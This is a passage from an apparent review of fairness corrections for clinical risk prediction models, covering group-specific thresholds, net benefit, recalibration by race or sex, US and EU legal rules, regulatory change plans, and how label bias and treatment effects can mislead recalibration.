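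The example probably overstates the usual loss, because its patients have only two levels of risk. When risk varies continuously, slightly lowering the threshold adds only patients just below the old one, for whom treatment is nearly worthwhile. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 patients fall within each percentage point of risk below a best threshold of 10%. Lowering the threshold to 8% loses about 0.4 net true positives per 1,000, while lowering it to 4% loses about 4. The second change is three times as large but loses nine times as much, because the hospital treats three times as many extra patients and their average risk is three times as far below the best threshold. More equal error rates may therefore justify a small adjustment, but rarely a large one.

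### A test with statin decisions

Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, asked whether training a model to be fair could do better than ordinary training followed by a well-chosen threshold. They used American insurance records from 2007 to 2019 to predict heart attack, stroke or fatal coronary disease within ten years in patients aged 40 to 75 who had no record of cardiovascular disease or statin use at the start. They gave more weight to patients they could follow, to account for comparable patients who left the data early.

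The analysis measured net benefit in terms of the reduction in risk from statins. It assumed that a moderate dose lowers everyone's ten-year risk by the same proportion, 27.5%, and that the drug's harms don't depend on risk. A statin is then worthwhile if the reduction in risk is greater than the harm. A treatment threshold of 7.5% therefore implies a harm equivalent to about 2.1 percentage points of risk (27.5% of 7.5%), and the 20% threshold for high-risk patients implies 5.5 points.

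The comparison covered four approaches:

- one ordinary model trained on everyone
- a separate model for each group
- models penalised during training for differences between groups in AUC or prediction error
- models trained to do as well as possible for the worst-served group

The researchers defined groups by race and ethnicity, by sex, by combinations of these, and by four conditions: type 1 diabetes, type 2 diabetes, chronic kidney disease and rheumatoid arthritis.

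No approach consistently gave every group more net benefit than the ordinary model. Separate models and one of the methods aimed at the worst-served group helped slightly in some groups. But when Pfohl and colleagues moved each group's threshold to correct for calibration errors, no alternative beat the ordinary model in any group. The earlier gains came from better calibration at the threshold, which a hospital could get more simply.

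A second experiment penalised models for violating equalized odds. Under the ordinary model, sensitivity and false-positive rate were highest for Black patients and lowest for Asian patients, matching the order of the groups' event rates. A strong penalty nearly removed these differences but clearly reduced net benefit in every group at both thresholds.

Most of that loss came from poor calibration. The penalty had pushed predictions towards the average, so the model overestimated low risks and underestimated high ones. Moving the thresholds to compensate recovered most of the lost net benefit, but it brought back differences in error rates about as large as the ordinary model's, or larger. A weak penalty did little harm and improved calibration, apparently because the ordinary model had overestimated risk.

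These results depend on several assumptions, most of which the researchers acknowledge. They assumed that recorded outcomes were equally reliable in every group, that the health system could treat everyone above the threshold, and that patients with the same risk would benefit equally. They also estimated the threshold corrections from held-out patients, apparently the same ones they used to measure net benefit, so a hospital correcting the threshold for a small group should expect to recover less net benefit. They tested equalized odds as a training penalty, not as an adjustment to a finished model, so the experiment is indirect evidence about equalized-odds post-processing.

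Pfohl and colleagues also warn that even the best threshold can't recover the benefit that a better model would provide.

### Comparing what each group gains

Net benefit is good for comparing two policies within a group but misleading for comparing groups. Treating nobody scores zero everywhere, although it leaves more people to suffer the event where the disease is common. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues therefore add the base rate back in:

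subgroup net benefit = 1 − base rate + λ × net benefit

Here λ measures how well the treatment works, from 0 if it is useless to 1 if it fully prevents the harm. They suggest setting λ to the proportion by which treatment lowers the risk of the event. A group in which nobody has the event, or in which treatment fully prevents its harm, scores 1.

If λ is 0.5 in the two-group example, group A scores 920 per 1,000 without treatment and group B scores 860, a gap of 60. A shared threshold of 10% raises the scores to 931 and 893 and narrows the gap to 38. It reduces inequality in health, even though sensitivity differs between the groups, because group B has more high-risk patients who benefit from treatment. Lowering group B's sensitivity to match group A's would widen the gap to 52. Raising group A's to match group B's would narrow it to 22, but only by making group A worse off than it would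 be without treatment.

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues applied the measure to a model of five-year diabetes risk in 477,558 members of UK Biobank, a British research cohort. People with a predicted risk of 15% or more would be referred to a programme to improve diet and exercise. The researchers set λ at 0.58, the risk reduction reported for one such programme.

With no programme, the scores per 10,000 people were 9,801 for white participants, 9,572 for Black participants and 9,380 for Asian participants. Using a model that included ethnicity raised them to 9,808, 9,597 and 9,435, respectively. The gap between white and Asian participants narrowed by 48 (95% confidence interval 32 to 66).

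A model without ethnicity underestimated risk for Asian participants. Their score was 32 points lower than with the model that included ethnicity, so they received only about 23 of a possible 55 points of improvement. Both models used the same threshold, so most of this difference probably comes from applying one threshold to predictions that are too low for one group. Referring a random 5% of people also narrowed the gap between white and Asian participants, but it did so by harming both groups with unnecessary referrals.

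### When there are too few places

If a hospital can treat everyone who would benefit, it doesn't have to choose between maximizing the total benefit and helping the worst-off group. The population's score is the weighted average of the groups' scores, so using the best threshold for each group also gives the population its best score.

Separate thresholds can help a disadvantaged group when treatment is scarce. Suppose the best threshold is a 10% risk, but a programme has room only for patients above 15%. The hospital could lower the threshold to 13% for the disadvantaged group and raise it for everyone else to stay within its limit. The extra patients treated in the disadvantaged group would still benefit because their risks are above 10%. If places were unlimited, lowering the group's threshold below 10% would harm them.

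Separate thresholds harm other patients, though the harm may be small. Replacing 100 patients at 16% risk with 100 at 14% means reaching two fewer people who will have the event. The harm grows as the two thresholds move apart.

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues measured this trade-off for lung cancer screening in 480,488 UK Biobank members. The models predicted cancer within six years, and people normally qualified for a scan at a predicted risk of 1.5%. About 5% of people qualified when scans were unlimited. The researchers then limited scans to 3% and 1% of people and tried pairs of thresholds from 1.5% to 10%, one for the most deprived fifth and one for everyone else. They kept each pair unless another was better for both the whole population and the most deprived fifth. The remaining pairs form a trade-off curve from which a health system could choose.

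| Limit on screening | Range in the whole population's score | Range in the most deprived fifth's score |
|---|---|---|
| 3% of people | 0.8 per 10,000 | 4.2 per 10,000 |
| 1% of people | 0.7 per 10,000 | 2.8 per 10,000 |

These figures suggest that giving up a little total benefit could help the most deprived people considerably, but the 4.2 is hard to explain. Unlimited screening improved the most deprived fifth's score by only 5.0, so some policies on the curve would have to give this group almost none of that improvement. Yet even the policy with the greatest total benefit should screen the people at highest risk, many of whom are in the most deprived fifth. The general pattern is plausible, but the size of the trade-off needs checking in other data.

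The curve can't determine how much total benefit a health system should give up to help the worst-off group. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues note that paying for more scans would reduce the need for this trade-off.

### Adjusting thresholds in New York

NYC Health + Hospitals, a system that serves many of New York's poorer patients, tried group thresholds on two models in its electronic records. One predicted emergency or other acute visits for asthma, and the other unplanned readmissions. *Identifying and mitigating algorithmic bias in the safety net* (Mackin, Major and colleagues, 2025) compared the share of events that each model missed across groups defined by race or ethnicity, sex, language and insurance. The largest differences were by race or ethnicity in the asthma model and by insurance in the readmission model, so the team tried to reduce those differences.

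The study counted a method as successful if differences in missed events were less than five percentage points, accuracy fell by less than 10%, and the number of alerts changed by less than 20%. Separate thresholds met all three conditions, while the alternative, reject-option classification, failed at least one.

Reject-option classification began as a way to handle uncertain cases. A computer might decide the clear cases and pass the uncertain ones to a human expert, as the textbook chapter *Post-processing Algorithms* explains. The fairness version instead changes decisions near the threshold according to the patient's group. For example, with a threshold of 10% and a margin of three percentage points, it might flag patients in one group at a risk of 7% or more and patients in the other at 13% or more. In this simple form, it is another way of setting group thresholds, with less freedom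 to choose them. That may be too crude when there are several ethnic groups or types of insurance, each with its own gap, though the New York team may have had other problems with it.

According to HIMSS's *Equitable Healthcare* (2026), a summary of a conference session on what appears to be the same project, the team wrote its own code because existing tools had sparse, outdated documentation. It then published the code and a guide for other health systems with limited resources. Threshold adjustment is cheap enough for hospitals that cannot afford to build a new model.

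The New York conditions do not include net benefit or calibration, and accuracy is a poor substitute because it treats a missed event and a false alarm as equally bad. In the two-group example, lowering group B's sensitivity to 50% raises the group's accuracy from 50% to 65% but reduces its net benefit by 28 net true positives per 1,000. The limit on alerts would have ruled out this change because it cuts group B's alerts by 42%, but a smaller change could pass.

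Whether the new thresholds helped patients in New York depends largely on why the models missed more events in some groups. If the models had underestimated risk in those groups, lower thresholds corrected the mistake. If the predictions were already accurate, the team gave up some net benefit to make error rates more equal. A hospital can tell which happened by comparing event rates among patients just above each group's new threshold. Similar rates suggest a correction, while rates of 5% in one group and 12% in another would mean that the hospital is flagging one group at a lower risk than the other. That could still be defensible if the alerts lead to a programme with too few places.

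### Mixed results elsewhere

Adjusting a finished model's output is still fairly uncommon in clinical research. *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* counted 267 papers that tried to reduce bias, and only 31 of them did it this way. Most of the others changed the training process or the data.

Studies that have tried group thresholds often report that some measure of performance got worse. *Evaluating and mitigating unfairness in multimodal remote mental health assessments* chose thresholds to bring classifiers closer to equalized odds. Error rates became significantly more equal, but the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of flagged people who have the condition, fell by 0.06 on average. In the study of medication for opioid use disorder, group thresholds narrowed gaps in false-positive rates, but often by raising one group's errors and sometimes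 both groups'.

Reducing a gap for one characteristic can also affect gaps for others. The mental health researchers found that adjusting thresholds for one characteristic made error rates more equal between groups for every characteristic they studied. Dang and colleagues, who compared seven methods on medical, non-medical and synthetic data, found that reducing a gap for one characteristic could widen it for another, depending on the method and how the characteristics were related. A hospital that adjusts thresholds by sex should therefore also check the results by ethnicity.

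*Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* describes a classifier for opioid misuse that missed a larger share of cases in some ethnic groups than in others. The research team first tried race-specific thresholds and then recalibrated the model for each racial group. Each method only partly reduced inequities in referrals for treatment and education. This is not surprising, because neither method improves how well a model ranks patients within a group.

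Whether group thresholds appear to work also depends on how a study defines success. In the two-group example, both ways of matching sensitivity would count as successes if a study measured only the sensitivity gap, even though one of them leaves group A worse off than it would be with no model.

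## Rules and disputes about using race or sex in a correction

A hospital can apply group recalibration or a group threshold only if it knows each patient's group. Corrections by age or sex attract little objection, but corrections by race are part of a long dispute over whether medical formulas should use race at all. They also raise legal questions in the United States and Europe.

### Why an intercept by race is a race term

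Take a model that leaves out race and predicts risk from other facts about the patient, x₁, x₂ and so on. Its predictions have the form logit(p_old) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … Now fit a separate intercept for each of two racial groups, A and B, and let G be 1 for patients in group B and 0 for everyone else. The recalibrated model is

logit(p_new) = (β₀ + a_A) + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + (a_B − a_A)·G

Giving each group its own intercept is equivalent to adding a race coefficient to the original model, equal to the difference between the two intercepts. If a_A is 0 and a_B is 0.5, belonging to group B multiplies a patient's odds by 1.65. A separate slope for each group also multiplies the weight of every predictor by a factor that depends on race. A race-specific threshold can produce the same treatment decisions as a race-specific intercept, so anyone who objects to race in the formula has little reason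 to accept a race-specific threshold.

A hospital can refit an intercept to its own recent patients, and the race term will shrink if the gap does, while a race coefficient in a published formula stays the same until someone revises the formula. This practical difference doesn't answer people who object to race terms in principle.

### The case against race terms

Vyas and colleagues made the best-known case against race terms in a 2020 article, *Hidden in Plain Sight*. They reviewed race-adjusted tools in several medical specialties and argued that many could direct attention or resources towards White patients. They wanted developers to ask whether strong evidence supports a race adjustment, whether a plausible mechanism explains the difference, and whether the adjustment would reduce or worsen inequities.

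Kidney function became the main example. Doctors usually use age, sex and the blood level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how fast the kidneys filter blood. A widely used 2009 equation, CKD-EPI, also multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black. On a log scale this adds 0.148, so it works like a group intercept. The multiplier raised an estimate of 18 to about 21, which could delay a Black patient's transplant because American patients can start accumulating waiting time at 20 or below.

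Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024) report in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* that many hospitals dropped the multiplier by giving everyone the figure for non-Black patients. This slightly increased diagnoses of chronic kidney disease among Black adults. But the multiplier had been included to keep the estimates calibrated, and without it the equation typically underestimated Black patients' kidney function, so some of them may have been wrongly diagnosed. Researchers later revised the equation to use cystatin C, another substance in the blood, and the new estimates were approximately calibrated without race.

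The critics and their opponents can both cite this example as support. Removing race alone made the estimates less accurate for Black patients, but using a better measurement made the race term unnecessary.

A race term can also reflect how patients entered the data. An American Heart Association score for patients in hospital with heart failure gives Black patients a lower risk because they were less likely to die than other patients in the data used to build it. Coots and colleagues suggest that the Black patients in those data may have had unusually good access to care. If so, the score could underestimate Black patients' risk at a hospital serving poorer patients and direct intensive care away from them. Group recalibration on that hospital's own patients could correct the error if it had enough of them.

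Some objections to using race in a correction don't depend on accuracy. Race is a social category, and its links with disease largely reflect differences in income, housing and medical care. Critics worry that a race term encourages doctors to treat those links as biological, and that patients will find it stigmatising.

### What leaving race out costs in diabetes screening

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues used their survey of 18,000 American adults to compare a diabetes model that included race and ethnicity with one based only on age and body mass index. The simpler model underestimated risk for Asian, Black and Hispanic patients and overestimated it for White patients.

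For example, the model gave a 30-year-old Asian patient with a body mass index of 21.5 a risk of about 1.15%, below the 1.5% threshold for screening, though close to 2% of such patients had diabetes. It gave a 40-year-old White patient with a body mass index of 20.5 a risk of 1.9%, when the actual rate was 1.3%. Nearly 14% of Asian patients would have missed a screening expected to benefit them, and about 9% of White patients would have had one expected to leave them worse off.

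These percentages probably overstate the harm. Coots and colleagues, an overlapping team, used the same survey to estimate the total benefit of screening under each model, assuming a fixed benefit for every case found and a fixed cost for every test. Including race raised the total benefit by only 0.2%, with similarly small gains in each racial group. The two models gave 94% of people the same advice, and most of the others had risks close to the threshold.

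At a threshold of 1.5%, screening 1,000 patients with a 2% risk is worth about 5 net true positives, while screening 1,000 patients with a 10% risk is worth about 86. A model can therefore be wrong about many people near the threshold without greatly reducing the benefit of screening. The result may not carry over to other decisions. Most adults in the survey were well above the diabetes threshold, and errors could reduce the benefit more for a treatment with more patients near its threshold. Coots and colleagues also describe their models, which have only two or three predictors, as illustrative.

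The analysis by Coots and colleagues doesn't settle the dispute, but it changes what each side has to show. Someone who wants to include race in this model has to argue that a gain of 0.2% outweighs the risk of stigma, which they treat as an unresolved drawback.

### A mixed result in colorectal cancer

In *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023) studied 4,230 patients in Southern California who had surgery for colorectal cancer. They predicted each patient's risk of the cancer returning within three years, which helps doctors decide how closely to follow the patient. The cancer returned in 9.5% of White patients, 12.5% of Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander patients, 13.0% of Hispanic patients and 13.8% of Black patients.

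A model without race was well calibrated overall, with a slope of 1.00, but its slope among Black patients was 1.51, meaning its predictions for them were too high at low risks and too low at high ones. When Khor and colleagues added race and ethnicity, with effects that could vary by cancer stage, the slope for Black patients improved to 1.09. The table shows the results at a decision threshold of 5%, with the figure for the model without race first. Standardised net benefit is a percentage of what a perfect model would achieve.

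| | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrences missed | 3.1% → 7.9% | 8.3% → 7.0% | 12.0% → 9.2% | 10.0% → 1.6% |
| False-positive rate | 69.1% → 64.1% | 65.0% → 74.9% | 70.0% → 75.7% | 64.4% → 81.9% |
| Standardised net benefit | 62.7 → 60.4 | 72.5 → 70.9 | 65.2 → 66.2 | 65.7 → 67.5 |

Khor and colleagues conclude that including race made the model fairer on several measures. That is true of calibration, and the model missed fewer recurrences in every minority group. The other evidence is weaker. The largest difference in AUC between groups narrowed from 0.073 to 0.047, but mainly because the AUC for Black patients, which had been the highest, fell from 0.79 to 0.76. No group's AUC rose. The largest difference in false-positive rates grew from 5.6 to 17.8 percentage points, the clearest change in the study because the confidence intervals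 don't overlap. Some growth was likely once the model accounted for minority patients' higher risk, so the growth alone doesn't show that the model is unfair.

The fall in net benefit for White and Black patients is more troubling. With race added, the model gave roughly 100 fewer false alarms among White patients but missed about 10 more recurrences. At a 5% threshold, one missed recurrence is as bad as 19 false alarms, so the additional missed recurrences outweighed the avoided false alarms. Among Black patients, the model found about one more recurrence but gave nearly 50 more false alarms. These numbers are small and the net benefit figures have no confidence intervals, so chance could explain the differences. For Hispanic patients, following everyone closely would have scored 67.5, higher than any of the models.

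Khor and colleagues also used race more fully, by building a separate model for each group. The AUC fell to 0.68 for both Hispanic and Asian patients, from 0.72 with a model that left out race. The Asian group had only about 60 recurrences, too few to estimate a full set of weights. However, with separate models the share of recurrences missed differed by only 1.2 percentage points between groups.

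### When using race leaves a group worse off

The colorectal study suggests a reasonable condition for using race, that each group should do better with the race term than without it. Otherwise, some patients would get more useful predictions by not reporting their race. Judged by net benefit, the first race-based model met this condition for Hispanic and Asian patients but not for Black or White patients. A hospital can check a group intercept the same way, using patients it did not use to fit the correction.

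Poor records can also make a correction fail this test. In a study of American veterans, *Performance of the Predicting Risk of Cardiovascular Disease Events Calculator*, race was missing for 16.1% of the comparison patients but 6.7% of those with rheumatoid arthritis, who had more contact with the health system. If people who see doctors less often are more likely to have no recorded race, a correction by race will leave many of them out. Khor and colleagues had no missing race records, partly because they drew on preferred language and birth certificates, but they had to exclude multiracial patients because there were too few.

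Correcting for a broad racial category can also leave predictions inaccurate for groups within it. In Au and colleagues' California data, a single correction that removed PREVENT's average overestimate for Asian adults would still leave Korean adults' predictions about 18% too high and would turn a small overestimate for Filipino adults into an underestimate of about 10%.

Research offers no general answer on whether to include race. Cary, Zink and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Racial And Ethnic Bias And Advancing Health Equity In Clinical Algorithms*, reviewed 109 articles, some of which favoured removing race while others favoured including it. Almost every article reported some success with its remedy. But only seven compared different remedies for racial bias, only one described a remedy in clinical use, and none was a prospective study.

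### PREVENT's middle course

The developers of PREVENT left race out but included other predictors that might make it less necessary. The equations include kidney function, and one version can add the Social Deprivation Index, which *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure* describes as a zip-code-based proxy for social conditions. PREVENT still has separate equations for men and women. American cardiologists have largely accepted this compromise, and *The coverage gap in PREVENT* counts three major guidelines that now endorse it.

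Dropping race did not obviously make predictions worse. Yan and colleagues compared PREVENT with the Pooled Cohort Equations, which use race, in 298,276 patients in Northern California. The two ranked patients about equally well in every racial and ethnic group. The older equations had calibration slopes well below 1 in every group, while PREVENT's were close to 1. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing race, because PREVENT also uses newer data and different predictors. A version of PREVENT with a race term might have done better still.

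Calibration gaps remain in some places, such as between White and Asian adults in Southern California. Neighbourhood deprivation may also be a weak substitute for race, since adding a similar index made no meaningful difference to PREVENT's performance in the veterans' study. *The coverage gap in PREVENT* warns that calibration tends to be worse in disadvantaged groups, whose laboratory results are often missing for reasons related to their risk. Standard methods of filling in missing values can't correct for that.

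Whether PREVENT needs further correction depends on where it is used. Hong and colleagues tested it at Duke University's health system in 127,151 people with complete records and 406,230 with some data missing. PREVENT already performed consistently across subgroups, and adapting the equations to local patients improved calibration only minimally and did not affect discrimination. Because there was little error to remove, a correction by race would probably have added more noise than accuracy.

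The Chinese study *Validation and Recalibration of PCE, China-PAR, and PREVENT Models* found that PREVENT was accurate for women but underestimated men's risk. Recalibration brought predictions closer to the observed rates. These results support a correction by sex, which few people would oppose.

Omitting race can still change who gets treatment. Coots and colleagues cite an estimate that replacing the older equations with PREVENT, which omits race, would make about 17 million fewer American adults eligible for statins or blood pressure drugs, and would affect a larger share of Black adults than White adults. The estimate is out of date for statins because the 2026 guideline has since lowered the thresholds. The older equations had overestimated risk in every racial group, and many of the people who would lose eligibility had little to gain from treatment.

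### What American law requires

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination based on race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money, which includes nearly all hospitals. The Department of Health and Human Services applied it to risk models in a 2024 rule. The rule, *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (eCFR, 2024), covers any "patient care decision support tool", whether automated or not, so it applies to paper formulas as well as machine-learning models.

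Section 92.210 of the rule bars a hospital from discriminating through its use of such a tool. Since May 2025, the hospital must also make reasonable efforts to identify which of its tools use inputs that measure race, sex, age or another protected characteristic, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. These two duties cover almost every clinical risk model, since nearly all use age. They would also cover a model that doesn't use race if a hospital recalibrated it with a separate intercept for each racial group.

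The section does not ban race as an input or specify what a hospital must do to reduce the risk. A hospital could plausibly meet the duty by checking calibration in each group and keeping or removing a race term based on the result.

A federal court struck down parts of the 2024 rule in October 2025, but only where they extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2026), the other provisions remain in force, and the court did not list § 92.210 among those it struck down.

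A more important change came in July 2026, under a different law. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. Regulations from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had also prohibited policies with a discriminatory effect, even if the discrimination was unintentional. HHS ended this form of liability, known as disparate impact, with immediate effect. It will still consider statistical disparities, along with other evidence, when it investigates whether discrimination was intentional.

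LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) lists the provisions the department removed, including one that had let a funded organisation give special consideration to race to reach groups it was not serving adequately. LeadingAge, an association of non-profit providers of care for older people, notes that the change applies only to Title VI. But Section 1557's ban on racial discrimination comes from Title VI, so the change may well affect how the department enforces § 92.210 in cases about race.

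The legal risk for hospitals has probably shifted from models that ignore race to corrections that use it. A model that ignores race but is less accurate for Black patients is now harder to challenge under Title VI. A correction by race treats patients differently on purpose, and § 92.210 has no explicit exception for corrections that improve accuracy. A hospital could argue that group recalibration gives each patient the most accurate estimate available. Race-specific thresholds meant to equalise error rates would be harder to defend, because they deliberately treat patients with the same risk differently. The department's civil rights director said the department would not press hospitals to "sort people by race to satisfy a statistic".

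### What European law allows

European data protection law treats racial or ethnic origin as a special category of personal data, which organisations may use only on limited grounds. Sex and age are not special categories, so a correction by sex is subject to fewer legal restrictions.

Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, exceptionally allows the provider of a high-risk AI system to use race and other sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough. It must also restrict access to the sensitive data, keep them from other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended.

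This permission suits auditing or retraining a model better than group recalibration. A developer can use ethnicity to find an error, improve the model and then delete the records. But a hospital that uses a different intercept for each ethnic group needs every new patient's ethnicity for as long as it uses the correction, and would probably need a separate legal ground, such as the one for providing medical care.

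The 2024 wording also covers providers, which develop AI systems or put them on the market, but not hospitals that only use them. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the permission to users and to other AI systems.

### Which changes need a regulator's approval

Recalibrating a model that counts as a medical device also changes a product that a regulator may already have approved. Under American law, some software that supports doctors' decisions is not a medical device if a doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so a simple published equation may not need approval.

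An American device manufacturer normally has to submit a new application to the Food and Drug Administration before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Under a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes future changes in advance and, if the agency authorises the plan, can make them without a new application. Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*, explain that a plan must cover the intended modifications, how the manufacturer will test them, and how it will reverse an update that worsens performance.

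Recalibration suits a plan that specifies a model's future changes in advance, because the form of the change is already known. A manufacturer could commit to refitting an intercept and slope every year, limiting how far they may move, and checking calibration in each group before release. Adding race-specific intercepts to a model whose plan covers only a correction for everyone would presumably require a new application if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

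Rotalinti and colleagues report an expert group's consensus on when drift, a change in a model's data or performance over time, should lead to action. The group, hosted by the UK's medicines and devices regulator, recommends considering how fast and how large the change is, what caused it and what harm it could do. A sudden, large change in a diagnostic tool may justify suspending it and notifying the authorities. For a slow, small change, closer monitoring and a planned recalibration during routine maintenance may be enough. The group sets no numerical limits, because the acceptable error depends on the clinical use.

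Rotalinti and colleagues point out that drift with little effect on overall safety may still disadvantage people protected by Britain's Equality Act, or make the use of their data unfair under data protection law. A manufacturer that monitored only overall performance could miss both problems.

Changing the decision threshold is still subject to regulation. The expert group treats it as a change to the model's definition of a positive result, with a large effect on performance and therefore on safety. A new threshold is sometimes the right repair. In one case the group describes, new software in mammography machines tripled the rate at which an unchanged AI system recalled women for further tests, and restoring acceptable performance required new thresholds for that software version.

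The manufacturer is mainly responsible for monitoring, while regulators rely on audits and reporting duties. A hospital that wants to correct a purchased model for its own patients has the outcome records required for group recalibration, but the manufacturer holds the approval, and its plan may not allow a different correction at every site.

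## When recorded outcomes mislead the correction

Recalibration fits a model's predictions to the outcomes in a hospital's records. If those records miss more events in one group than in another, the corrected predictions will be too low for that group, even though a calibration check against the same records will show a good fit. A similar problem arises when the records are accurate but treatment has prevented some of the events the model predicted.

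### Events missing from the records

Suppose two groups of 1,000 patients both have a true event rate of 20%, and a model correctly predicts an average of 20% for both. The hospital records every event in group A but only 75% of those in group B, so its data contain 200 events for group A and 150 for group B. Recalibrating by group leaves group A's predictions unchanged and lowers group B's average to 15%. Group B's observed-to-expected ratio improves from 0.75 to 1, but its predictions, which were correct on average before the correction, are now too low.

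If the hospital misses a quarter of group B's events at every level of risk, and the correction follows the records closely, a group B patient with a true risk of 7.5% gets a prediction of about 5.6%. With a treatment threshold of 7.5% predicted risk, group B patients would qualify only if their true risk was 10% or more. A larger sample would only make the estimate of the wrong rate more precise. Multicalibration has the same weakness because it compares predictions with recorded rates in every group on its list.

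This is label bias, an error in the recorded outcome that differs between groups. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* traces it to clinicians' judgement, limited resources and unequal access to care. *Bias in medical AI* points out that even a formal diagnosis reflects one clinician's subjective decision. The error can also be overdiagnosis. If doctors diagnose high blood pressure too readily in one group, recalibration will raise that group's predictions too far. Net benefit calculations are equally vulnerable to label bias, so the statin study by Pfohl and colleagues had to assume that outcomes were equally reliable in every group.

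### A programme that used cost to measure need

The best-known case involves the choice of outcome rather than careless record-keeping. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm that a large academic hospital used to select patients for a care management programme. The programme gave people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The programme automatically identified patients with scores in the top 3% for enrolment and asked doctors to consider others above the 55th percentile. The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015.

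The algorithm did not use race, and it predicted each patient's medical costs in the coming year as a proxy for need. Calibration works the same way for dollar amounts as for probabilities, and the cost predictions were well calibrated by race. At the median score, actual costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059.

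Yet Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients, a difference of 26.3%. This was because the health system spent about $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of conditions. Recalibrating the algorithm by race would have raised Black patients' predicted costs by only 3% or 4% relative to White patients', far too little to make up for the difference in illness.

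To estimate the effect on enrolment, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients automatically identified for enrolment from 17.7% to 46.5%. No real model could achieve this, because the simulation used illnesses the hospital learned about only later.

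A more realistic test was to train new models on the same hospital's data, changing only the outcome they predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores under each model.

| Outcome predicted | Black share of these patients | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
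| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Training the model to predict illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group. The new model was worse at finding high-cost patients but better at finding sick ones, so whether it is an improvement depends on the programme's purpose.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients nationally and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a version that kept the same predictors and training process but predicted a combination of health and cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

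Even the number of chronic conditions is an imperfect measure of need, because it includes only conditions that a doctor has diagnosed. Black patients in the study made fewer outpatient visits (4.3 a year against 4.9), so their records may well have missed more illness. If so, the true gap was larger than 26.3%.

### When treatment prevents the predicted event

Treatment can mislead a correction even when every recorded outcome is accurate. Suppose a model correctly predicts that a group of patients has a 20% risk without treatment. Doctors treat them all, which lowers their risk to 8%. The model then appears to overestimate risk, so the hospital recalibrates it to predict 8%. If doctors treat only patients with a predicted risk above 10%, they will leave similar patients untreated, with a 20% risk.

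Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, compare this problem to vaccination against influenza. A high predicted risk leads to widespread vaccination, infections fall, and a model fitted to the new data makes vaccination look unnecessary. They show mathematically that the refitted model estimates risk under the old model's influence, not the risk patients would face if that model were not in use. Repeated updating can make the predictions swing between two values.

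Unequal treatment can turn this error into a gap between groups. In *Accounting for treatment use when validating a prognostic model*, Pajouheshnia, Peelen and colleagues (2017) simulated a model that correctly predicted untreated risk in a population where 20% would have the event. They gave some patients a treatment that halved the odds of the event, and higher-risk patients were more likely to receive it. The ratio of observed to expected events fell to 0.87 with a quarter of patients treated, 0.76 with half treated and 0.66 with three-quarters treated.

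If doctors treated a quarter of one group and three-quarters of another, recalibration would lower the average prediction from 20% to about 17% in the first group and 13% in the second. The groups would then have different predictions despite having the same risk without treatment. The group with better care would be harmed more, because its future patients would be less likely to reach the threshold. Label bias, by contrast, often harms the group with worse access to care.

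Treatment can also distort a comparison of sensitivity. Suppose 100 patients in each of two groups would have the event without treatment, and the model flags 60 of them in each group. In group A, doctors treat the flagged patients and prevent half of their events, leaving 30 events among the flagged patients and 40 among the unflagged. Sensitivity appears to be 30 out of 70, or 43%. In group B, nobody acts on the model, and sensitivity is 60%. A hospital seeking equal opportunity would lower group A's threshold, which would direct more treatment to the group that already gets more.

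*Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) proves that equal error rates across groups on recorded outcomes imply equal error rates on outcomes without treatment only under strong conditions. In the paper's experiments, a method that reduced the gap in error rates on recorded outcomes increased the gap on outcomes without treatment. The data were synthetic or came from a child welfare hotline, so the size of the effect in hospitals is unknown.

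A pessimistic prediction can also cause the outcome it predicts. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* illustrates this with a patient who has severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. A model predicts a 9% chance of survival, below the 10% required to receive a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body. The patient doesn't get the machine and dies. The death makes the model appear well calibrated, and retraining on such deaths further lowers predicted survival for similar patients.

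### Estimating risk without treatment

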